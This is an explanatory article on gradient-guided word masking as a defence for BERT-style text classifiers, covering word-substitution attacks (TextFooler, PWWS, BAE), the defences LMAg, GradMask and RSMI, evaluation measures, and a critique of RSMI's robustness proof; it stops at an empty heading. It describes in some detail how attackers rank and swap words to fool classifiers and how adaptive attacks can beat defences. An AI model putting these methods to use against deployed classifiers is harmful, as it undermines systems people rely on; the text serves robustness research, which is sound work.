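# Masking salient words, chosen by gradient attribution, as a defence against adversarial text

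## Attacks on text classifiers and how a defence is tested

An adversarial text is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a language model gives the wrong output for it, while a human reader still takes it to mean the same thing. Often the alteration touches only a few words. Gradient-guided masking is a defence against such texts. It uses the model's gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to a small change at each point of the input, to guess which words matter most. It then swaps those words for a neutral placeholder and takes the prediction from whatever text remains. (The similar phrase "gradient masking" means something else in computer security: a defence that hides useful gradients from the attacker.)

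Researchers have studied the method mainly on text classifiers, which assign a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, or one of four topics for a news item. Many of the experiments use BERT, a Google model, or its close relatives. BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. It looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, and passes the vectors through layers that mix information from both directions along the text. A special token at the start of every input gets a final vector that represents the whole text, and one extra layer turns that vector into a probability for each label. The most probable label is the prediction, and its probability is the model's confidence. During fine-tuning, the last stage of training, the whole network learns the task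 from labelled examples.

### Word substitution

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give an example in *TextAttack*, a software library that collects published attacks. A BERT sentiment classifier labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" makes the same classifier label the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

The attacker starts from a text x with correct label y and looks for a text x′ such that f(x′) ≠ y and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε, where f is the classifier, Sim measures similarity in meaning and ε is the minimum similarity allowed. Because words are discrete, the attacker cannot change a text by a small amount in a chosen direction, as is possible with the pixels of an image, and has to search through replacements instead. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the text, so practical attacks first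 choose which positions to change and then choose the replacements.

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built the attack TextFooler for someone who cannot see inside the model and can only submit texts and read back labels and confidence scores. It deletes each word in turn and records the damage:

importance of w = P(y | text) − P(y | text without w)

If the deletion alone changes the label, the score also counts the rise in the new label's probability. TextFooler then skips function words such as "the" and works down the list. For each word, it gathers up to 50 near-synonyms, drops those that are a different part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much, and submits the rest to the classifier. If any flip the label, the attack keeps whichever of these is closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that most lowers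 the classifier's confidence in the correct label and moves to the next word.

Probability weighted word saliency (PWWS) orders the words differently. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) compute two numbers for each word. The saliency S is the fall in the correct label's probability when an "unknown" token replaces the word, and ΔP is the fall when its most damaging synonym replaces it. The word's score is softmax(S) × ΔP, where the softmax rescales the saliencies so that they sum to one. An important word with no harmful synonym therefore ranks lower than it would by saliency alone. The attack replaces words with these synonyms, starting from the highest score, until the label changes. Replacing a word with an "unknown" token to measure its saliency is almost the same operation that a masking defence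 performs.

BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) also ranks words by deletion, but its candidate replacements come from a language model that fills the gap where the word stood, which makes the results more grammatical. Given "Our server was great and we had perfect service", TextFooler produced "Our server was tremendous and we assumed faultless services", while BAE produced "Our server was decent and we had outstanding service". The language model does not necessarily preserve meaning, and may well offer "bad" for "good" in "the food was good", so BAE filters its candidates by similarity. Other versions of the attack insert new tokens beside the important word. All versions stop at the first misclassification.

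These attacks work well on undefended models. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% on single-sentence film reviews and from 94.2% to 12.5% on AG News, a set of news items in four topics. It changed 16.7% of the words in the reviews, or three or four words in a typical review, and 22.0% of the words in the news items, or about nine words per item. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) reports that current attacks on transformer classifiers, the family that includes BERT, often succeed more than 90% of the time.

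Some attacks that count as successful make the meaning of the text doubtful. When Garg and Ramakrishnan asked people to judge the sentiment of texts from three datasets, the annotators got 90 to 96% of the originals right but only 79 to 83% of TextFooler's versions. No defence can be expected to recover the original label of a text whose meaning has become doubtful.

### Why the altered words should be influential

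Masking can only help if the words an attacker changed also weigh heavily in the classifier's decision. Jin and colleagues found evidence that TextFooler depends on choosing such words. When they turned off its word ranking and replaced the same share of words by the same rules, but at random positions, BERT's accuracy stayed at 68.3% on the film reviews and 80.8% on AG News.

That evidence concerns the words the attacker removed. The defender sees only their replacements, and "spotless" may not affect the prediction as much as "perfect" did. The search procedure provides some evidence about the replacements. In all three attacks, the last replacement changes the predicted label, so restoring the original word would restore the correct prediction. But the defender does not know the original word and can only mask its replacement, which may not have the same effect. If an attack changed nine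 words, the other eight may also still push the prediction towards the wrong label.

Xu, Berti-Equille and colleagues (2022), in *In Situ Augmentation for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, explicitly assume that altered words tend to have a high impact on the prediction and so to increase the gradient norm. Jin and colleagues note that an attacker with full access to the model could easily find the important words by inspecting gradients. TextFooler deletes words one by one to find them only because its attacker lacks that access, which the defender has.

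An attack that stops as soon as the predicted label flips usually ends just past the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which a classifier's two most probable labels tie. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) confirmed this in *ADDMU* by measuring the gap between the top two probabilities. They found that a leading detector of adversarial texts mostly caught those with a small gap and missed those with a large one, so it was detecting closeness to the boundary more than tampering.

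Ren and colleagues give examples of altered text that lands just past the classifier's decision boundary and of text that lands far past it. Changing "publishing" to "publication" moved a news item from 91% confidence in Business to 34% in Science and Technology, a narrow lead among four labels. Changing "nuclear" to "atomic" moved another item from 74% confidence in the right topic to 87% in a wrong one. Replacing a word is a discrete change, so it sometimes moves the text far past the boundary, as "spotless" did.

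An adversarial text that sits just over the classifier's decision boundary may return to the correct side under almost any disturbance. A recovered label therefore does not prove that the mask found the altered word, since masking a random word might have worked as well. Attackers can also move texts further from the boundary with little loss of meaning. Yin and colleagues made "far-boundary" texts by continuing the search until the wrong label reached a set probability, 0.9 on most of their datasets. Human raters scored how well the meaning survived on a five-point scale. On one set of film reviews, they gave these texts 3.90, against 3.96 for the ordinary adversarial versions.

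### The mask token

BERT's vocabulary already contains a neutral placeholder, the mask token, which was used in its first stage of training. In that stage, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens in each passage at random and trained the model to recover them from the words on either side. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with the mask token and 10% with a random token, and left 10% unchanged. The model was therefore trained extensively to build a usable representation of a passage with missing words. It was also trained a little on wrong words, since about 1.5% of the tokens it processed were random replacements.

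Pretraining on masked text only partly prepares a classifier to label it. Devlin and colleagues point out that the mask token never appears during ordinary fine-tuning, so the classifier has had no labelled examples of masked text. Its tolerance of masking also depends on some context being left. A long review repeats its verdict many times, but masking "good" in "the food was good" removes the only word that gives the verdict.

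The defence in *GradMask* (Moon, Joty and Chi, 2022) assumes that in an unaltered text the surrounding words make up for the masked ones. Measurements on long film reviews support this. When the three most salient tokens were masked, the average squared change in confidence was 4.3 for unaltered texts and 59.8 for adversarial ones, out of a maximum of 100. Part of this difference may arise because adversarial texts tend to lie near the classifier's decision boundary.

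Defenders can use the masked text in two ways. In masked inference, they accept the classifier's label for it. In detection, they compare the classifier's predictions before and after masking and reject the input if the predictions differ too much. The two uses need different evaluation measures.

### Measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy, also known as accuracy under attack or after-attack accuracy, is the share of all test texts that it still labels correctly once the attacker has had a try at them. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the attack turns into errors:

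attack success rate = (clean accuracy − robust accuracy) / clean accuracy

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, report a clean accuracy of 94.5% and a robust accuracy of 19.1% for BERT on AG News under TextFooler. Out of 1,000 texts, the classifier gets 945 right before the attack and 191 after it. The attack therefore flips 754 of the 945, a success rate of 79.8%, which is close to the 79.6% they report. Dividing by all 1,000 texts would give 75.4%, but that would include the 55 texts the classifier got wrong before the attack. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) explains that such texts are left out because ordinary errors would confound the result. The success rate should be reported with clean accuracy, because it is 50% both for a classifier whose accuracy falls from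 90% to 45% and for one whose accuracy falls from 60% to 30%.

Robust accuracy also depends on how much freedom the attacker has. For an undefended BERT on AG News under TextFooler, Jin and colleagues report 12.5%, Li and colleagues 19.1% and Xu and colleagues 9.9%. Li and colleagues capped the share of altered words at 30% and the number of queries at 50 per word of text, among other limits. Settings like these can raise robust accuracy by several points on their own, so a defended score means little without an undefended score from the same experiment.

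A detector gives each input a suspicion score and rejects those above a threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of adversarial texts it rejects, and its false positive rate is the share of unaltered texts it rejects. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect separation. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector rejects 95% of adversarial texts.

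To continue the example, a detector with an FPR95 of 10% would catch 716 of the 754 successful attacks and reject 100 of the 1,000 clean texts. Detection tests usually contain equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts, unlike real traffic. If one message in a hundred were adversarial, the same detector would reject 95 attacks and 990 clean messages out of every 10,000 messages.

AUROC can hide this kind of problem. On far-boundary texts, one detector that Yin and colleagues tested kept an AUROC between 73% and 85%, but its F1 score fell below the 50% they give for random guessing when the threshold was set to allow 10% false positives. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are genuine.

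### What the attacker knows

Here f is the original classifier, f′ is the defended one, and A(x, f) is the text that an attack produces from x by querying f. A fixed-example test counts how often f′ correctly labels texts A(x, f) that were made in advance, against the undefended model. Tuck and Verma use this kind of test, and their test set contains only texts that fooled f.

Fixed-example tests overstate how well a defence works, because adversarial texts are fitted closely to the model that the attacker searched against. Jin and colleagues took film reviews altered to fool a small convolutional network and gave them to BERT, which labelled 90.2% of them correctly, about the same as on unaltered reviews. The convolutional network correctly labelled 84.1% of the reviews that had fooled BERT. Neither model had a defence. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the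 altered texts fooled other models much more often, and accuracies ranged from 49% to 68%. On some datasets, a high score in a fixed-example test may therefore show little more than that f′ differs from f.

A query attacker runs the same standard attack on the defended classifier, so the test measures how often f′ labels A(x, f′) correctly. If a replacement that would have fooled f fails on f′, the search continues. Xu and colleagues consider this more realistic, because anyone who encounters a deployed system encounters the defended version. The query attacker still does not use knowledge of how the defence works.

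*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and staying within the stated limits on what the attacker may see and change. Against masking, such an attack could choose replacement words that the masking rule would not mask. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls evaluation against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". Existing attacks were developed against existing defences, and they may fail on a new one for incidental reasons that a small change to the attack would overcome.

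A defence may still be vulnerable even if its designers report an adaptive evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had attempted such evaluations. No single strategy would have been enough for all thirteen, and each attack had to be tuned to its target.

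## How gradients choose the words to mask

A defender who holds the classifier can measure how sensitive its prediction is to each token of an incoming text. The usual measure is gradient saliency:

saliency of token t = ‖∂L/∂e_t‖₂, where L = −log P(ŷ | text)

Here e_t is the token's embedding (768 numbers in the standard size of BERT), ŷ is the label that the classifier predicts, and L is the loss, which is small when the classifier is confident of that label. The gradient ∂L/∂e_t measures how fast the loss would change with a small change to each number in the embedding, and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) combines these rates into a single number. The calculation uses embeddings because words are discrete and can't be changed by a small amount. A single backward pass, the operation that computes gradients during training, gives the scores of all the tokens.

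If the embedding of token t moves by a small step d, the loss changes by about (∂L/∂e_t)·d. The most harmful step of length r therefore raises the loss by about r times the gradient's norm, which is the token's saliency. A high score means that a small change to the token's embedding, in the worst direction, would do more damage than the same size of change to a lower-scoring token. The score is only a rough guide to what a real substitution can do, because swapping "perfect" for "spotless" is not a small step and the available synonyms limit its direction.

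Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, use the same reasoning to explain why attackers favour words with large gradients. Attackers try to raise the loss, and the loss is steepest with respect to these words. This argument is also about the original words, not their replacements.

The defender also lacks the true label and has to compute the loss for the predicted label, which is wrong whenever the attack has worked. With only two labels, this does no harm to the ranking. If z is the logarithm of the odds between the two labels, the saliency computed for either label c is

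(1 − P(c)) × ‖∂z/∂e_t‖₂

With two labels, the factor in front is the same for every token, so the tokens rank in the same order whichever label the defender assumes. With three or more labels, as in AG News, the gradient mixes the competing labels in proportions that depend on the assumed label, so a wrong label can change the order.

Most defences score tokens, but an attacker changes words, and a word may consist of several tokens. Tuck and Verma's detector, GPS, adds up the norms of all the tokens in a word. This raises the scores of words that the tokenizer splits into many tokens. That may help when an attacker picks rare synonyms, but it also raises the scores of long technical words that the attacker hasn't changed.

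### Sensitivity and contribution

Gradient saliency measures how much changing a token could shift the prediction, not how much the token contributes to the current prediction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) calls the first quantity "sensitivity" and reserves "saliency" for the second, but in the masking defences, "saliency" means the gradient norm.

Two common scores, gradient times input and integrated gradients, estimate the contribution. Gradient times input is the dot product of a token's gradient with its embedding. Its sign separates words that push towards a label from words that push against it. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) point out in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* that the L2 norm cannot make this distinction because it is never negative. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over small steps along a straight line from a blank baseline,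 such as a row of mask tokens, to the text's embeddings. It then takes the dot product of that average with the difference between the text's embeddings and the baseline.

Integrated gradients were designed to deal with saturation, where a model fits its task so well that its gradients can be close to zero even at words that matter. Saturation is a smaller problem for masking than for explaining a prediction, because masking depends on how the words rank. In a two-label classifier, high confidence shrinks the factor 1 − P(c), which scales down the saliency of every token without changing their ranking. Only saturation deeper in the network would change the ranking, because it can affect some tokens more than others.

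For BERT, the best evidence favours unsigned scores over signed estimates of contribution, even though a defender wants to remove the words that push towards the wrong label. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted artificial tokens in film reviews and online comments and made those tokens determine the label, either singly or in pairs. They trained classifiers on a mixture of ordinary and altered texts, then confirmed that the classifiers had learned to use the tokens. Accuracy on altered test texts was close to 100%, against 50% for models trained without the tokens. They therefore knew which tokens decided each prediction and could count how many of them each score ranked at the top.

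On BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient found at least 99% of the planted tokens in seven of nine settings and 87% in the worst. Gradient times input found between 29% and 59%. Integrated gradients found between 47% and 99% with mask tokens as the baseline, which worked better than most alternatives. Taking the mean of the 768 rates instead of their norm cut the share found to between 34% and 46%.

The advantage did not carry over to an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text one token at a time. On the LSTM, gradient times input beat the norm in seven of the nine settings. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to steer large language models and vision-language models, reports that integrated gradients were the most reliable of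 the methods it compared. The evidence for the plain norm is therefore limited to BERT-like classifiers.

Even for BERT, the planted-token test is easier than a real attack, because the classifier had learned from thousands of examples that the planted tokens were decisive. The classifier may have had little training on an attacker's synonym, and a dozen unchanged words may influence the prediction too. The test shows that the gradient norm identifies the words a BERT classifier relies on, including those an attacker hasn't changed.

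Two networks with nearly the same predictions can also have very different gradients. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) merged a BERT sentiment classifier with a small network trained to produce large gradients at the first word and give all labels nearly equal scores. The merged model agreed with the original on 99% of texts. But when they ranked words by the size of gradient times input, the first word came top in 99.5% of sentences, compared with 8.3% for the original. Scores from integrated gradients hardly changed. A defender who downloads a classifier from a stranger therefore cannot tell from its accuracy whether its gradients are useful for masking.

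### Rewriting the influential words

Once the tokens have scores, the simplest rule is to mask the highest ones. Xu and colleagues saw a danger in it. If a rule hides every adjective in a film review, nothing remains to show whether the critic liked the film, and a language model that fills the gaps may well write a review with the opposite verdict. Their method LMAg, short for language-model-based augmentation using gradient guidance, therefore treats saliency as a set of odds. It leaves the classifier itself unchanged and works as follows:

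1. Compute the saliency of every token at the predicted label.
2. Draw a fifth of the positions at random, with chances proportional to saliency raised to the power 0.6, and put mask tokens there.
3. Have a BERT language model fill in the text, and pass the result to the classifier.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are ten rewrites, and return the label that most of them receive.

The exponent controls how closely the draw follows the gradient. At 0, every token would have the same chance of being drawn, and at 1, the chances would be proportional to saliency. At 0.6, a token with ten times the saliency of another is about four times as likely to be drawn in a single draw. Some of the rewrites will therefore keep an original word that the classifier relies on, and some will also keep the attacker's word.

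Each rewrite masks a fifth of the text, which is a lot to remove. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, AG News items averaged 54 tokens, so each rewrite masked about ten of them. Long film reviews averaged 305 tokens and lost about 61. To keep the replacement words close to the subject, they first fine-tuned the language model on the classifier's training texts for 5,000 steps.

The language model fills every gap, so the classifier never has to process a mask token, which ordinary fine-tuning does not prepare it for. The refilling also makes it harder to tell what the mask achieves. In LMAg, the language model proposes the most likely token at every position, including those not drawn for masking, so it can replace an odd synonym that the gradient failed to pick out. When LMAg recovers a label, the recovery may be due to the choice of positions, the language model's tendency to produce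 ordinary wording, or the vote over ten versions.

### Flagging texts that change when masked

GradMask uses the same saliency for detection. Its score requires one masked copy of the text, and the procedure involves no random draw:

1. Predict the label ŷ and compute every token's saliency at that label.
2. Replace the K tokens with the highest saliency by mask tokens.
3. Run the classifier on the masked text and compute the score (P(ŷ | text) − P(ŷ | masked text))².
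4. Reject the text if the score exceeds a threshold.

The algorithm sets K, the number of tokens to mask, as a fixed share of the text's length, though the reported experiments masked only one to three. The method adds one backward pass and one more prediction to the classifier's usual prediction. The classifier needs no retraining, and the detector has no trained parts, only a threshold.

Moon and colleagues base the rule on a conjecture. An attack searches for replacement words that change this particular classifier's output, so removing those words should change its confidence far more than removing a naturally occurring word. In their example, an attacker has changed "compelling" to "compel" in a review containing the phrase "not that compelling to make a documentary". GradMask masks "compel" but also "documentary", which nobody had altered. Masking an unaltered word does little harm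 to detection as long as the confidence still changes, but a defence that has to return a label needs the remaining words to support the right one.

The square in the score is meant to give large changes more weight, and in a test on long film reviews it raised AUROC from 71% to 95%. The extra weight alone cannot explain that gain, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and squaring preserves the order of the absolute changes. Squaring also removes the sign, so a rise in confidence counts as much as a fall. Without the square, a text whose predicted label becomes more probable after masking gets a negative score and looks less suspicious than a clean text.

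Masking the most influential tokens works badly when one or two words also determine the answer in unaltered texts. Moon and colleagues tested GradMask on WinoGrande, a set of puzzles in which changing one or two words alters what an ambiguous reference points to. Its AUROC was 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The classifier itself solved only 72% of the puzzles, which may explain part of the low AUROC.

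A later detector, GradMLMD, combines GradMask's selection with LMAg's refilling. It masks the 30% of words with the highest saliency, one at a time. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, generates three fillings for each gap, and the detector counts how often a filling changes the predicted label. Using the gradient mainly reduces computation, because an earlier version of the detector masked every word in turn.

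To check the shortcut, Zhang and colleagues tried masking every word and listed those whose fillings changed the label at most a third of the time. They then compared this list with the 70% of words that the gradient would skip. On average, 86% of the skipped words were on the list. But the list covered at least 70% of the words in a typical text, so words skipped at random would also have been on it at least 70% of the time, and the gradient improves on chance by less than the 86% suggests.

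### Training on masked text

LMAg and GradMask work with an existing classifier without retraining it. In *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023) train one specifically for masked inference. Their system, RSMI, also adds random Gaussian noise to the output of three or four of the network's internal layers, both in training and in use. Averaging predictions over this noise, a technique called randomized smoothing, makes the output change more gradually, which gives a provable guarantee against small changes to the embeddings.

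In each training step, RSMI first runs the text through the noisy network and computes the gradients of the loss at the true label, which the training data supply. It uses these gradients to mask the two to four most salient tokens. It also adds the gradients to the embeddings, which makes the task harder. The network then learns to predict the true label from the masked and perturbed text.

Masking changes which words the classifier can rely on. Take the review "A perfect film, and I left the cinema happy". If a classifier depends almost entirely on "perfect", that word has the highest saliency and is masked, but the training label is still "positive". The classifier can then lower the loss only by using the remaining words, such as "happy". If it comes to depend on "happy", that word gains saliency and is masked next. Random masking would have a similar but weaker effect, because it would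 usually hide a word that the classifier barely relied on.

Training also gives the classifier labelled practice with the mask token itself. Moon and colleagues describe what a classifier should ideally do with a gap by means of an identity from probability theory. Write m for the masked text and w for a word that could stand in the gap:

P(label | m) = Σ_w P(label | m with w in the gap) × P(w | m)

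An ideal masked prediction is an average over all the words that could fill the gap, weighted by how likely each one is. Moon and colleagues compare this with older defences that replace words with synonyms and average the results, and note that masking needs no list of synonyms. LMAg does something similar explicitly, but fills each mask with only the single most likely word. Masking differs from the synonym defences in that context alone does not restrict the fillings to synonyms. When opposites fit the gap equally well, the prediction defaults to the classifier's prior for a typical review.

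At prediction time, RSMI computes saliency at the predicted label and takes up to two votes:

1. Mask the M most salient tokens, with M between two and four, and run the masked text through the noisy network five times.
2. If the leading label passes a statistical test for consensus, return it.
3. Otherwise make 50 new masked copies, each with M masks at random positions among the N most salient tokens (N being larger than M), run each copy through the network, and return the majority label.

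Clean texts should mostly reach agreement in the first vote, leaving the second vote, which takes more computation, for adversarial texts, which are less stable under noise. The published test for consensus is a one-tailed binomial test with a level of 0.98, but the printed algorithm does not specify which tail. Only the lower tail makes sense. Five tosses of a fair coin give at most four heads with probability 0.969 and at most five with probability 1, so only a unanimous vote passes at a level of 0.98. With the upper tail, no vote on the datasets that Moon and colleagues used could pass, and every text would go to the second round.

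When Moon and colleagues ran attacks against RSMI, they replaced its final vote with an average of the logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. TextFooler and PWWS need confidence scores, which a vote would hide without making the classifier harder to fool. The attacker must still deal with masks that can change each time RSMI processes the same text, because RSMI estimates the gradients from a single noisy run.

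An RSMI classifier differs from an ordinary one even before it masks anything at prediction time, because it has trained on masked text and disturbed embeddings and its internal layers are noisy. A comparison between RSMI and an undefended BERT therefore measures the combined effect of these differences and the masking at prediction time. In a timing test on a question-answering task, the whole procedure made prediction 3.5 times slower and training 1.9 times slower.

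### A worked illustration

The numbers that follow are invented to show how the rule behaves. They come from no experiment. A review consists of three words, "watchable, funny, superb". The classifier gives each word a score for how favourable it is and adds the scores with fixed weights:

logit = 0.2 × (first score) + 0.3 × (second score) + 0.5 × (third score)

A logit above zero means "positive", and the probability of that label is 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). A masked word scores 0. "Watchable" scores 0.5 and adds 0.10 to the logit, "funny" scores 1.0 and adds 0.30, and "superb" scores 1.5 and adds 0.75, so the logit is +1.15.

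If each score responds equally strongly to a small change in its word's embedding, a word's saliency is its weight times a factor that all three words share. "Superb" then has the highest saliency because of its position, and any other word in that position would too.

This is a simplified picture of attention, the mechanism by which BERT and its relatives combine words. Lopardo and colleagues derived the exact gradient for a classifier with one layer of attention. With a single attention head, their theorem reduces to

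∂f/∂e_t = α_t × (a + c_t × b)

where f is the logit and α_t is the attention weight of token t. The vectors a and b are the same for every token, and the number c_t measures how far the token's own contribution departs from the average. The first term, α_t × a, is the effect of changing what the token contributes while its weight stays fixed. The second is the effect of shifting attention towards it. The illustration keeps only the first term and also fixes the weights. In a real network, an attacker's word can raise or lower its own saliency, both by attracting attention and by standing out from its neighbours. Lopardo and colleagues caution that their analysis may not carry over directly to networks with many layers.

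If an attacker replaces "superb" with "stupendous", which this classifier wrongly scores at −2.0, the logit falls to −0.60 and the label turns negative. In a separate attack on the original review, the attacker keeps "superb" but replaces "watchable" with "viewable", scored at −2.5, and "funny" with "comical", scored at −2.0, which gives a logit of −0.35. In all three texts, the rule masks the last word, which has the largest weight.

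| Text | Logit | Logit after masking the last word | Label after masking | GradMask score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| watchable, funny, superb | +1.15 | +0.40 | positive | 0.026 |
| watchable, funny, stupendous | −0.60 | +0.40 | positive | 0.060 |
| viewable, comical, superb | −0.35 | −1.10 | negative | 0.027 |

Masking "stupendous" removes the only word the attacker introduced, and the classifier recovers the correct label from the two original words. In "viewable, comical, superb", the same rule masks the only word that still indicates a favourable review, so the classifier moves further from the correct label.

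GradMask's scores for "stupendous" and the clean review differ by a factor of more than two. For "viewable, comical, superb", the probability of the wrong label rises from 0.587 to 0.750, a squared change of 0.027. For the clean review, the probability of the right label falls from 0.760 to 0.599, a squared change of 0.026, which is too close for any sensible threshold to separate the two.

A signed score would have avoided the mistake. In "viewable, comical, superb", the three words contribute −0.50, −0.60 and +0.75. A rule that masked the word most strongly supporting the predicted label would hide "comical" and bring the logit to +0.25, which gives the correct label. Gradient times input computes exactly these contributions in a model this simple. In BERT, though, it was much worse than the gradient norm at finding decisive tokens, so it may not work as a remedy there.

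LMAg's random draw also changes which attack is more likely to succeed. With three words it masks one at a time, and the exponent of 0.6 turns the weights into chances of 25%, 32% and 43%. This example leaves out the refilling, so a masked word scores 0. Against "stupendous", only masking the last word restores the label, and at least six of ten draws do so 23% of the time. Against "viewable" and "comical", masking either word restores the label, and at least six of ten draws do so 55% of the time. Random sampling is therefore less reliable than the fixed rule against the first attack, but it sometimes stops the second, which defeats the fixed rule.

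Masked inference can even create a weakness. Suppose the attacker changes only "funny" to "comical". The undefended classifier computes 0.10 − 0.60 + 0.75 = +0.25 and still classifies the review correctly. The defended classifier masks "superb" first, so it computes 0.10 − 0.60 = −0.50 and misclassifies it. An attacker who searches against the defended classifier could find this change without knowing about the masking.

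The illustration also shows how training on masked text can make gradients less useful for choosing which words to mask. Suppose the weights can vary freely and the classifier takes one training step on the clean review with "superb" masked. The masked word contributes nothing, so its weight stays at 0.5, while the weights of the other two words grow in proportion to their scores. With a step size of 0.5, the weights become 0.30, 0.50 and 0.50. The classifier now depends less on any single word, as intended, but "funny" and "superb" have practically the same saliency. If all three weights were equal, every word would have the same saliency whatever its score, and the gradient would provide no basis for masking "stupendous" rather than "watchable".

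## What has been proved about masking

Researchers have proved robustness for two kinds of randomised text classifier, those that add random noise to a text's representation and those that mask words at random. Neither proof covers gradient-guided masking. There are theoretical arguments for gradient-guided masking, but each relies on assumptions that real attacks can violate.

### The guarantee for RSMI's noise

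Moon and colleagues state a theorem for RSMI, their system of noisy layers and masked inference. According to the theorem, the predicted label stays the same as long as an attacker moves the text's embeddings by no more than a certain distance, called the radius:

‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ 1/(2σ₁) × (1 + σ₂²) × … × (1 + σ_L²) × (Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b))

Here x is the original text, with all its embeddings joined into one long vector, and x′ is the altered text. The standard deviation of the noise in layer l is σ_l. The averaged probabilities of the most likely and second most likely labels are p_a and p_b. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve; for example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The radius grows as p_a rises or p_b falls.

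The guarantee comes from the Gaussian noise, and neither the formula nor its proof involves masking. The noise spreads each text into a cloud of nearby points. If two texts are close together, their clouds mostly overlap, so the average prediction cannot differ much between them.

For noise added directly to the input, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that the radius is

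R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b))

and that the two probabilities alone cannot justify a larger one. Moon and colleagues quote this result, and their own formula should reduce to it when there is only one noisy layer. But they have σ₁ in the denominator, so more noise in that layer would shrink the radius.

The mistake comes from a step that rescales the noise. For noise with a standard deviation of 1, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves that Φ⁻¹ of the averaged probability changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. For a standard deviation of σ, the limit is 1/σ, but Moon and colleagues give it as σ. If σ is 0.4, one of their settings, and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the correct radius for one noisy layer is 0.51, while their formula gives 3.20.

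The factors (1 + σ²) don't hold in general either. The proof treats each layer's output as a bell-shaped function of its input, which noise would flatten. But if a layer only multiplies its input by fixed weights, the noise averages out to zero and the averaged layer is exactly as steep as the original.

A sound guarantee still holds for the internal representation to which RSMI first adds noise. The averaged prediction cannot change if a word swap moves that representation by less than the correct radius. Converting this into a radius for the embeddings would require a limit on how much the layers below can magnify a small difference.

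Even a correct radius in embedding space would be of limited use against word swaps, because an attacker can choose a word whose embedding is far from the original. The distance also grows with the number of swaps. For example, nine swaps that each move an embedding by r move the whole text by 3r. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that an altered text may fall outside the radius and describe their study as limited to empirical validation.

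The theorem compares two texts passing through the same noisy network, but at prediction time RSMI chooses the masks separately for each text. If swapping a word changes which positions are masked, the two masked texts also differ wherever only one of them has a mask, and those differences may be much larger than the swap itself.

### Two arguments for masked inference

Moon and colleagues also interpret masked inference as a weighted average over the words that could fill the gap. The underlying identity is correct for probabilities, but a trained classifier may not satisfy it, because ordinary training does not ensure that its output for the masked text equals the weighted average of its outputs for the filled-in texts.

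The comparison with synonym-based defences also fails when words with opposite meanings fit the gap. As an invented example, suppose "good" has a 60% chance of filling the gap in "the food was …" and "bad" has a 40% chance, and the classifier gives the positive label a probability of 0.95 for "good" and 0.05 for "bad". The average is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. If the original word was "good", an average over its synonyms would stay close to 0.95.

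The identity holds for a gap at any position, so it gives no reason to choose the gap by gradient. When an attacker has changed several words, any that are left unmasked also influence which fillings seem likely.

The other argument concerns how steeply the classifier's output can change. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the distance its input moves. Moon and colleagues take L to be the largest gradient in the text. They argue that masking the token with that gradient lowers the limit from L to L′, which reduces the effect an attack can have.

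A gradient measured at one text doesn't limit the gradient at other texts, so a classifier can have a small gradient at the original text and a large one a short distance away. Masking also changes the text rather than the classifier, and the remaining tokens may have larger gradients afterwards.

The invented review "watchable, funny, superb" from the previous section is an example. If we leave out the factor that all the words share, the saliency of "superb" is 0.5 × 0.240 = 0.120, where 0.240 is one minus the classifier's confidence. Masking "superb" lowers the confidence, so one minus the confidence rises to 0.401, and the saliency of "funny" rises from 0.072 to 0.3 × 0.401 = 0.120. The largest gradient in the text is therefore as large as it was before masking.

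The argument also works only if the mask token is not much further from the original word than the attacker's word is. If the attacker uses a synonym, that synonym may well be closer to the original word than the mask token is.

### Saliency and the attacker's steps

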